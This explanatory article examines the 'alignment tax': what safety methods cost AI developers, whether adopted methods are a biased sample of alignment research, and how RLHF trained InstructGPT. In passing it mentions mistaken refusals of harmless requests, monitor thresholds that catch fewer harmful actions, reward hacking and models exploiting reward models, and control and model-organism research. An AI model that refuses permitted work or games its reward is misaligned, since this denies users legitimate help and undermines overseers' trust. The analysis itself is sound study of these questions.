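# AI developers' preference for low-cost safety methods, and what it means for measuring alignment progress

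## What a safety method costs a developer, and how it can pay

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Researchers have proposed and tested many ways to train a model, filter its training text, monitor it while it works, and check its answers before users see them. The companies that build and sell AI systems use only some of these methods. Critics say the companies choose methods that improve the product or have few drawbacks for the business, and neglect those that weaken performance, take money or time, or drive users away. If the critics are right, how much can anyone learn about the research from a list of the methods in use?

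The field's output is every safety method that alignment research has proposed and tested. The adopted set is the smaller group that developers use in training or running deployed systems. Some writers regard the adopted set as a biased sample of the output, while others reply that cheap, usable methods are exactly what the research should produce. Both positions depend on what "cheap" means.

### The alignment tax

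The alignment tax, sometimes called the "safety tax", is the usual name for the performance lost, or the extra money or time needed, when an AI system is aligned. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who popularised it and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what one wants and having a competent AI. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

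In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computers. One takes every shortcut. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The extra time would go into building parts for transparency and monitoring, running longer tests, waiting for people to approve the system's major actions, and stopping to investigate whenever something odd happened. The support for this estimate is mostly analogy (NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line), so it is a judgement about a kind of system that nobody had built.

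More recent work uses benchmarks to measure the tax on finished models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a model's score on a general set of tests before safety training and subtracts its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) does much the same for the reasoning ability of models that work through a problem before answering, but counts the tax as zero when the score holds steady or rises. That definition therefore can't show whether a safety method improves a model's reasoning.

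A small drop in average performance can also hide a large drop on one benchmark. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Geodesic Research trained small language models on extra synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. Average performance across seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which Geodesic considered minimal. But when the documents were included throughout training, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%, while the score for following instructions did not change. Geodesic could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of this may be chance. Still, the small average drop would not do much to reassure a developer whose customers cared about physical reasoning.

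### Performance, development and delay

Benchmark scores measure only one of the ways alignment can burden a developer. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early period of ChatGPT. Most of its examples come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that the company trained to follow instructions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer.

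A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than its predecessor on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text back into the process.

A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work: researchers' time, computing, software, and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost about 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a much smaller fraction of the development cost. Leike added that in practice developers tend to spend more on aligning a larger model, because more is at stake.

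A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, the delay was about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could align a model in about three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike warned against projecting that trend forward, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques, which will need new infrastructure.

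The earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar division between performance, cost and date, and discusses when each one matters. Suppose that the first AI system to reach a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A rival system that arrives 100 days later then loses, even if it is twice as capable at half the price. In an economy that changes gradually over decades, the same delay would hardly matter, and price and performance would decide the outcome. A method's tax therefore depends on the developer's situation as well as on the method. For example, the harm from a month's delay depends on who else is about to release something. Leike was concerned that companies in a competitive market cannot bear large taxes unless everyone has to pay them.

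### Turning lost performance into compute

Percentage points on a benchmark are hard to compare with salaries or months. Leike therefore suggested expressing a performance tax as computation, which has a price. Suppose an aligned model is worse at some task than the unaligned model, and the developer makes up the difference by spending more computation each time the model answers. If it takes T% more computation to get back to the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. Writing C for the computation that the unaligned model uses and C′ for what the aligned model needs to match it:

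T = 100 × (C′ − C) / C

A developer can improve performance like this by having the model generate several answers and keeping the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to do as well as the unaligned model does with one, then C′ = 2C and the tax is 100%.

In Leike's other example, a model needs four draws on 10% of tasks, and Leike multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%. This counts all four draws as extra, although the unaligned model would have needed one of them anyway. The two-draw example counted only the additional draw. If we do the same here, 90% of tasks still take one draw and 10% take four, so C′ = 0.9C + 0.1 × 4C = 1.3C, and the tax is 30%. In general, n draws on a fraction f of tasks give a tax of f × (n − 1).

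This formula assumes that every task uses the same amount of computation, which is often untrue. If each answer in the difficult 10% takes three times as much computation as an ordinary answer, those tasks account for a quarter of the original total, and the tax is 75%. The formula also leaves out the cost of choosing the best answer.

### Costs that the conversion misses

The conversion works only when extra computation can restore the capabilities a model lost through alignment, and often it cannot. If a developer removed some knowledge from the training data, for example, drawing more samples from the model will not restore it, so the alignment tax on questions that need that knowledge has no finite value.

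Refusals of legitimate requests are the most familiar case. Sampling another response may get past a model's own reluctance, but not past a classifier, a separate program that blocks the request before the model can answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures both kinds of refusal in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using a benchmark of harmless requests that models are prone to mistake for harmful ones. The classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Comparing only the model before and after its safety training would have missed nearly three quarters of these mistaken refusals. The benchmark's requests are unusually awkward, so an ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals. On XSTest, an older and easier benchmark, the models in the study consistently refused no more than 2.8% of prompts.

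Refusals can also drive users away, though the loss can be substantial for one service and negligible for another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the loss by using the fact that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts. Kireyev took logs of real conversations with 15 models, kept those that opened with a risky prompt, and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, which included the newer GPT-4.1-mini, there was no distinguishable effect. These figures cover all refusals of risky prompts, including those any sensible developer would want, and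 they measure whether a user continued one conversation, not whether the user cancelled an account.

Safety methods can also make users wait. A check that must finish before the user sees anything delays every reply, even if it uses hardly any computation, whereas generating four answers in parallel takes four times the computation of one answer but not much longer. Engineering complexity is harder to measure. A method that needs a new training algorithm takes up scarce engineering time and can break other parts of the system. *Alignment Pretraining* counts complexity and lost capability as the two parts of the safety tax, and argues that developers are more likely to use a technique when both are low. Its own method adds little complexity because a developer adds documents to the existing training data, needs no new algorithm or architecture, and can do this in the last 1% of the base model's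 training without starting again.

### Net cost and the negative alignment tax

Safety methods can also earn or save a developer money by making a product easier to use, reassuring cautious customers, or preventing an expensive scandal. A method's net cost is what it costs the developer minus what it gains the developer commercially. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year to run and brings in $5 million a year, after other expenses, from hospitals that would not buy the product without it. Its net cost is minus $3 million a year. For a company that sells role-play chatbots, the same filter might win no customers and lose many. Net cost therefore depends on the developer as well as the method, so no single ranking of methods from cheap to expensive will be right for every developer.

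A safety method has a negative alignment tax when it leaves the developer better off. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that a significant tax, which the field used to expect, looks increasingly unlikely. A method can have drawbacks and still be profitable, as InstructGPT probably was. It did worse on some benchmarks and took months of work, but according to Leike most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to untuned models of similar size, which are difficult to use because they are not trained to help. Leike gives no revenue figures, so its profitability is a reasonable inference from customers' preference.

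The result depends on which model is used for comparison. An untuned model is a weak baseline, and Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might carry their own alignment tax. Suppose a developer first trains a model to be helpful and then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The two steps together may be a net benefit compared with the untuned model, even if the refusal training is a net loss compared with the helpful model. The second comparison is the one that matters to a manager deciding whether to include refusal training.

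James Brady, who works on the AI research assistant Elicit, calls a safety method an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to help align future transformative AI systems and to improve the company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. If the company expects the method to help with alignment but hurt its bottom line over that period, the method is a tax. Because the period is so short, a monitoring system that loses money for two years and then sells widely to banks counts as a tax. The definition also depends on what the company expects, and a company can pass over a profitable method because nobody there knew it would pay.

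### What counts as adoption

"In use" is no more precise than "cheap" unless we specify how much use is enough. The lowest level is research use, where a developer's staff try a method on an experimental model. This doesn't count as adoption, because no deployed system depends on the method. The next level is use in one product or at a few companies. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The highest level is standard practice, and the clearest example is RLHF, which the same report calls well-established. Watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can identify it later, is somewhere in between and harder to classify, because the tools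 exist but the report found that developers apply them inconsistently. Counting every method used in at least one product will give a much higher total than counting only standard practice, so two people can disagree about the field's progress merely because they require different levels of use.

Outsiders have trouble telling which safety methods developers use. *Alignment Pretraining* describes two methods as common at leading developers: deliberative alignment (training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers) and constitutional AI (training a model with AI feedback based on written principles). For each method, it cites only one paper, by the company that invented it. These papers are good evidence that the inventors use their own methods, but weak evidence that other developers do.

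Companies are under little pressure to fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including what safeguards they added after a model's main training and how well those safeguards work. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, and only a few of the questions concern safeguards. In the 2024 edition, developers scored 31% on average for openness about the measures they take against risks, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

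A company's silence about a method is therefore poor evidence that the company does not use it. Companies are also likely to disclose some methods more readily than others. A company has reason to publicise a safeguard that reassures regulators, even an expensive one, and, as Brady points out, to keep a profitable one secret for as long as it can. Some of the cheapest methods in use may be missing from any list an outsider can compile.

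## The view that adopted methods are a biased sample

Even a complete list of the safety methods in use could give a distorted picture of alignment research. Methods get onto the list because developers choose them, and developers have good reasons to choose methods with a low net cost. People who distrust the list as a measure of progress usually reason as follows:

1. Developers compare the net costs of safety methods.
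2. Customers can leave a developer whose product becomes worse, slower or more expensive.
3. Developers therefore avoid or abandon many costly methods, including some that work.
4. Methods that help the product therefore make up a larger share of the adopted set than of the field's output.

Suppose researchers have developed 20 methods that all reduce risk, and that 5 of them improve the product while 15 make it worse. If developers adopt 4 of the 5 and 1 of the 15, the methods that improve the product are a quarter of those developed but four fifths of those adopted. This can happen without bad faith if developers are less willing to adopt methods that make their products worse.

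### Why developers avoid costly methods

Developers have a reason to choose cheaper safety methods even without competition. As Leike pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a company without rivals would still lose money if a safety method weakened performance, added development costs or delayed release. If customers would pay $2 million a day for an unaligned model, delaying release by a month for extra safety work would lose about $60 million in sales.

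Managers may feel these losses more keenly than they feel distant risks. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), their incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and many AI companies are start-ups that are spending their cash rapidly. At least one leading developer is no longer short of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. But Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which gives it a strong reason to keep revenue growing.

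Competition adds to the pressure. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where several companies sell similar models. If that meant 10% more computation and the developer passed on the whole cost, a customer who would spend $1 million a year with a less careful rival would pay about $1.1 million for equal results. Leike expected a difference of that size to drive away many customers in the long run, especially businesses whose own software sends requests to the model, which can easily switch suppliers, but didn't estimate how many would leave. A developer might absorb the cost, or keep customers who like something else about its model, so the 10% is an illustration and not a measured threshold.

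Leike's real-world example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and reached more users. Leike called this only a correlation, because the products differed in several other respects. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free. Some customers may have avoided DALL·E 2 because of its restrictions, but we can't tell how many from this example.

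Cost may also matter less when a developer adopts a method to satisfy somebody else. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes situations where developers choose the methods that reduce risk most for a given cost. For example, valuable employees who threaten to quit might win concessions up to a certain total cost and ask for the most effective ones within it. But a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will look for the cheapest way to satisfy them. Its choice then depends partly on how easily outsiders can understand and verify a method, and on who likes it. Redwood Research considers cost an important predictor of adoption in these cases, though perhaps not the main one. The adopted methods would still be a biased sample, but the bias would favour methods that impress outsiders, which may not be the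 ones that help the product.

### Weaker settings

A list of adopted methods doesn't show how thoroughly a developer uses each one. Many safety methods can be applied to different degrees. A developer can test a new model for two days or two months. It can require a person to approve everything an AI agent does, or only payments above $10,000. It can give the agent access to the whole internet or to a handful of websites. The safer option usually makes the system slower or less capable.

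Some safety work pays for itself, because a developer needs a certain amount of testing to build a product that works. Any further testing is a net cost. A developer can therefore adopt a method but use it only as much as suits the business.

A monitor might give each of an agent's actions a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and block everything above a threshold. A threshold of 50 might catch 90% of harmful actions but also block 2% of legitimate ones, while a threshold of 95 might catch 30% and block hardly any legitimate ones. A developer using either threshold has adopted the monitor, but someone who had read only the test results for 50 would think a developer using 95 was catching three times as many harmful actions as it really was.

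Something similar may have happened with responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to certain safeguards, or to stopping, if its models become dangerous enough. Anthropic published the first in 2023. *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April 2026, argues that many of other companies' later policies were much less strict or less precise, and that many don't cover ending a deployment. A vague promise costs less than a promise to withdraw a product, so selection by cost could explain the difference. But some of those companies may have thought the risks were smaller.

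Safety tests can also be weak in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that a company has a reason to design tests that its own models are likely to pass. Hiring an outside firm to design the tests solves only part of the problem, since companies may prefer firms whose tests are easier.

### What companies choose to study

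Selection can begin with funding, before any methods exist to adopt. If companies mostly fund research they expect to help their products, the methods the field produces will already be skewed towards that kind. Comparing the adopted methods with all the methods produced would then miss part of the bias.

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by research area and considered companies' incentives to work on each area, based on how the work would affect their reputation, their ability to meet regulations and the usefulness of their products. The table gives the number of papers in each area and Delaney and colleagues' view of the area's usefulness.

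| Research area | Papers | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: using people's judgements to guide training | 31 | Large benefit |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model reaches its answers | 19 | Indirect, but possibly significant |
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses, sometimes at the expense of peak performance |
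| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | May suggest ways to make systems more capable |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to acquire power | 3 | Could significantly limit what systems can do |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they believe | 3 | Large benefit |
| Safety by design: alternatives to current training methods, with stronger guarantees | 2 | Unlikely to help current products |
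| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Little, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms: building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Control: limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | Little, except by allowing wider use |

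Some of these counts fit the idea that companies favour research that helps their products. Human feedback has the clearest commercial benefit and by far the most papers, and several areas with few papers offer little benefit to current products. But honesty has only three papers even though it would also make products much more useful, while interpretability has 19 despite a less direct benefit. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may have so many papers because of the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of them. Anthropic researchers also pioneered the study of model organisms, despite incentives that seemed to discourage it.

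The table covers only published papers, and companies have a motive to hide research that improves their products from competitors. That might explain why there were so few papers on honesty. But if companies are most likely to keep their most profitable research secret, the number of papers is a poor measure of whether they favour it. The figures also describe an earlier stage of the field. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper by anyone that was explicitly framed as work on control.

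In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from companies and universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. When several institutions contributed to a paper, they credited each with a fraction of it. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578.

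Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people use AI systems, such as misinformation, factual errors, persuasion and copyright violations, and with sensitive settings such as medicine and finance. Matching papers made up 4% of the companies' generative AI research and 6% of the universities'. The researchers concluded that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research priorities.

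The detailed counts only partly support that conclusion. Misinformation featured in about 1.5% of the universities' papers but only 0.5% of the companies'. Factual and coding errors, which directly annoy paying customers, featured in 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities'. Both results make commercial sense. But a company avoiding research that might embarrass it would presumably also avoid flattery, persuasion and addictiveness, and the two rates for those subjects were almost equal, at about 0.4%. That search also included "reward hacking", where a model exploits flaws in its training signal, which companies have technical reasons to study. Other differences may have nothing to do with profit. The universities wrote about medical settings more often, perhaps because several of them have medical schools.

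Strauss and colleagues also blame the belief that the gravest danger is that a model might one day act on its own with catastrophic results. A company that held this belief would concentrate on aligning and testing models before release even if it ignored profit. Because either motive could produce the same counts, the counts are consistent with commercial selection but don't show that it happened. To show it, we would need to see companies change their research when a topic's commercial value changed but its scientific promise did not. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%), which is hard to reconcile with a general neglect of safety.

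Paper counts are an even weaker guide to what companies use. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies deploy both widely.

### Safeguards that only cautious developers use

Developers differ in their willingness to pay, meaning the highest net cost at which they will still adopt a method. A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that this difference could lead safety research to raise P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. On this argument, new safeguards are optional without regulation, so cautious developers adopt them and slow down while reckless developers carry on. More capable models attract more investment and are better at helping to build their successors, so a small lead grows. Eventually the reckless developers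 are so far ahead that the cautious ones hardly matter, and the leading developer is likely to be more reckless than if safety research had been weak to begin with. The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy so that every developer has to use the safeguards.

The author thinks the weakest premise may be that caution slows a developer down, and lists several ways the argument could fail. Research might make safety tests cheaper to run, and businesses might prefer careful suppliers. Reckless developers might suffer failures that set them back, or might adopt enough of the research to end up safer than they would have been without it. The argument also applies only to safeguards that, on balance, put a developer at a substantial disadvantage. If a method improves the product, a reckless developer has as much reason to use it as anyone else, and a cautious developer doesn't fall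 behind by using it.

The post cites Anthropic's dispute with the US government as evidence that caution can be expensive. Anthropic had refused to agree that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and has warned investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases.

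This is a real commercial cost, but it came from restricting what a customer could do with the models, so it does not show that a technical safeguard slowed Anthropic's research. The dispute also had not crippled the company by the autumn. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, although this was slow growth for Anthropic.

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic is prepared to have outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will join broader measures to slow frontier AI only if the whole industry does. This makes the post's forecast less likely, because a cautious developer that refuses the most expensive measures unless its rivals share the cost can't fall far behind by adopting them. Such a refusal is also what we would expect if developers select methods by cost.

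The number of adopted safety methods could rise while the share of AI use they cover falls, because developers differ in caution and market share. A method that one cautious company uses counts as adopted even if that company is losing customers to less careful rivals.

### Unrepresentative, overstated or understated?

Critics who call the adopted set a biased sample may mean that it is unrepresentative, that it overstates progress, or that it understates progress. If developers are less likely to use costly methods, the methods in use will cost less on average than the field's output as a whole, which is enough to make the set unrepresentative in cost. But the adopted methods could still be typical in how much they reduce risk. In the example of 20 methods, the five that improve the product might protect people as well as the other 15 do.

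The adopted set overstates progress only if the methods in use also do less about the important dangers than their number suggests. RLHF, for instance, depends on people judging a model's answers, and Delaney and colleagues note that this gets harder as models produce work that people don't fully understand. If more capable systems need methods that are still expensive, developers could keep adopting cheap ones and appear to make steady progress while the hardest problems remained unsolved. Counting a method as if developers used it at full strength, when they use a weaker setting, can also overstate progress.

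The claim that the adopted set understates progress assumes that many of the unused methods work. But developers pass over methods that fail as well as methods that cost too much. *Have we already lost?* argues that several ambitious research programmes, including ambitious forms of mechanistic interpretability, have not produced massive results. This is one essay's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that every unused method works. In the example, developers adopted 5 of the 20 methods and all 20 worked, so the adopted set contained only a quarter of the working methods. If only 2 of the 15 unused methods worked, the adopted set would contain 5 of the 7 working methods.

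A list of the safety methods in use might overstate one kind of progress, how well deployed systems are protected against severe dangers, and understate another by leaving out much of what researchers know how to do.

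## The view that cheap methods are what research should produce

A bias towards cheap methods is a problem if the methods companies adopt are supposed to show everything researchers know, but less of one if the goal of research is to produce methods that companies will use. On this view, a method that works but costs too much is unfinished, and the methods in use are the ones researchers have finished.

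### Paying the tax or reducing it

*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them agree to accept it together. The other is for researchers to reduce it, either by advancing kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by finding aligned versions of existing algorithms for which the tax is small.

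Either response can get a method adopted. Suppose a monitor has a net cost of $8 million a year and a developer is willing to pay $3 million. A regulator or a worried board could make the developer willing to pay $8 million, or researchers could cut the net cost to $3 million. But someone has to persuade each developer to pay more, and may have to do it again when competition gets tougher. Once researchers publish a cheaper method, every developer can use it, including those with little interest in safety.

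A safety method prevents harm only if developers use it, however well it performs in experiments. Suppose one method prevents 80% of harmful incidents, but only developers with 5% of the market will accept its cost. Another prevents 20%, and developers with 90% of the market adopt it. If each developer's share of incidents matches its market share, the first method prevents 4% of all incidents and the second prevents 18%. This comparison works for common, moderate harms, but if only the first method could prevent a particular catastrophe, wide use of the second would not help.

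Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, made low cost an explicit research goal in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people a reason to prefer more capable but unaligned models, and they warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They also valued working on a real product because customers' use of it showed them what worked. They conceded that improving today's systems doesn't directly address the problems that will arise only with systems more capable than people.

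Leike argues that low cost matters much less if AI systems come to do much of the alignment research, because a system used for research inside a lab has no customers to lose. If the research needed for a new model takes computing worth 1% of the model's development cost, using an aligned system that needs eleven times as much computation (a tax of 1,000%) would raise that to only 11%. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, depending on how much research there is to do. Delay would still matter, because capabilities could advance faster than the research. A method that is far too expensive for a chatbot may therefore still be worth developing for alignment research.

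### Safety methods that pay for themselves

If developers adopt whatever is profitable, researchers could look for safety methods that make money, as Brady argues in *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*. Start-ups are good at finding profitable ideas, Brady writes, but they choose only among the ideas they know about. They tend to plan a month or two ahead and make small improvements to whatever already works. They also tend to keep their discoveries secret, so a profitable method can go unused elsewhere for years.

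Brady sees two ways for outsiders to change what companies do. They can change which methods are profitable, through regulation, public pressure or the preferences of talented job candidates. Volvo, for instance, spent decades advertising crumple zones and airbags, and built a valuable brand on safety. Brady doubts that AI companies can do the same yet, because the public doesn't know enough about the risks. Outsiders can also find methods that are already profitable and show companies that they are.

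Brady's main example is factored cognition, which means splitting a hard problem into small tasks, solving each separately and combining the results. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure in older patients. A single large model could read the literature and write a confident answer that is hard to check. A factored system might use one step to find trials, another to reject those with the wrong patients, a third to extract the doses and results, and a fourth to combine them. The doctor can inspect any step. If splitting up the work produces poor answers, a developer can instead divide the job of checking the answer into small tasks.

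Brady expects this to be safer because each model is small and has a narrow task that people can supervise. The usual alternative is to build ever larger models and train them until they stop doing obviously dangerous things, which Brady calls "an inherently fragile scheme". Elicit, which helps researchers review scientific literature, follows the steps of a systematic review. Its customers stake their reputations on what they publish, so they want accurate answers they can trace to a source. According to Brady, because customers pay for reliability, Elicit doesn't need separate teams to build the product and to make it reliable.

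As Elicit's head of engineering, Brady has a stake in this argument. The post calls Elicit the best current example of a safety method that pays, and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. It gives no figures for how much more accurate the factored system is, what the extra steps cost, or how many customers choose Elicit because of them.

The argument is also stronger for some customers than for others. Someone who wants a birthday poem gains nothing from being able to inspect each step. Even customers who care about accuracy may care less about how a system achieves it. If a single large model became more accurate than the factored system, many of them would have a reason to switch, and keeping the factored system's safety advantage would mean accepting lower accuracy. Brady doesn't expect profitable methods to be enough and also wants regulation and other independent protections.

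### The case for a negative tax

People who write about the alignment tax often treat zero, where a developer loses nothing by aligning a system, as the best possible result. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should aim for less than zero, because companies will keep building more capable AI while there is so much money in it. According to the paper, a developer that doesn't care about safety has no strong reason to adopt a method with no tax, but it will adopt one that improves its product to keep up with its rivals. The paper's ideal is a method that would eliminate the risk of human extinction and improve AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

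The post says that nothing like this exists but offers some modest examples. The main one is RLHF, which every leading developer had adopted, including some that seemed to care little about alignment. The post also quotes Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic found that its alignment training made large models more capable, but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable. If that pattern holds, a method that reduces the capabilities of small models can improve those of larger ones.

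Another example is process supervision, where a developer rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. The post's strongest evidence for it is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and did four times as well as its predecessor on a difficult test of resistance to misuse. But a reader replied that OpenAI neither confirms nor denies in its documentation that it used process supervision to train o1. Without knowing that, we can't attribute the improvement to process supervision. The post's remaining proposal, to build concern for others into the core of an AI system, is a research idea with no results yet.

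The post came from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, and drew on a survey the company had run that spring. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a sample of about 125 alignment researchers, all with grant funding at the time. About 70% disagreed that researchers should not do alignment work that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

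These results support a negative tax less strongly than they might appear to. AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on two internet forums and offering to donate $40 to charity per respondent, so the sample may not represent the field. It did include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% of the respondents helped lead an alignment organisation. The statements were also easy to reject, because "some probability" could mean one in a million, and a single project that served both goals would show that they are not mutually exclusive.

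More importantly, both statements are about which research people should do, not whether an aligned system costs more than an unaligned one. A researcher who believed in a large alignment tax could reject both. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, more than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio's explanation for the answers is that these researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research adds little to the speed. The survey therefore suggests that they would tolerate work on methods with a negative tax, but not that they think such methods are common.

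Another reader objected that a method can improve a product and still be a tax. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on alignment training, which brings in an extra $12 million. The method appears to have gained the developer $2 million. But if the same engineers could have brought in $15 million by spending the money on something else, the developer is $3 million worse off for choosing alignment. AE Studio replied that an alignment method may sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a particular capability. That is possible, but a developer has to compare the method with its best alternative to find out.

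### How RLHF trains a model

RLHF is the best-documented example of a safety method that helped a product. Researchers developed it with simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarise text. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-3 on the kinds of requests its customers were sending.

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. If someone typed a question, GPT-3 might answer it or produce a list of similar questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would do what the user asked. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

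1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some of which customers had submitted and some of which the contractors had made up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produced between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer.
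3. The first model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

Ranking gets a lot of information out of each contractor. Ranking four responses gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model gives every response a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely it is that a person would prefer one response to the other. For responses A and B with scores a and b:

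Probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. OpenAI adjusted the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

The reward model is only an imperfect copy of the contractors' judgement. A model that pursues high scores without restraint can find strange answers that the reward model likes and people don't. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score when the model moved too far from its behaviour after the first step:

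Adjusted score = score − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to its answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned to that answer after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to give some answer, the penalty is about 0.3. An unusual answer has to score well enough to offset the penalty.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

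The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's response 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with well-chosen examples, so some of InstructGPT's advantage came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting.

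The researchers checked two other ways the comparison could have been unfair. Most of the test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, so the researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They also asked contractors who had produced none of the training data to judge the responses. InstructGPT won by similar margins both times.

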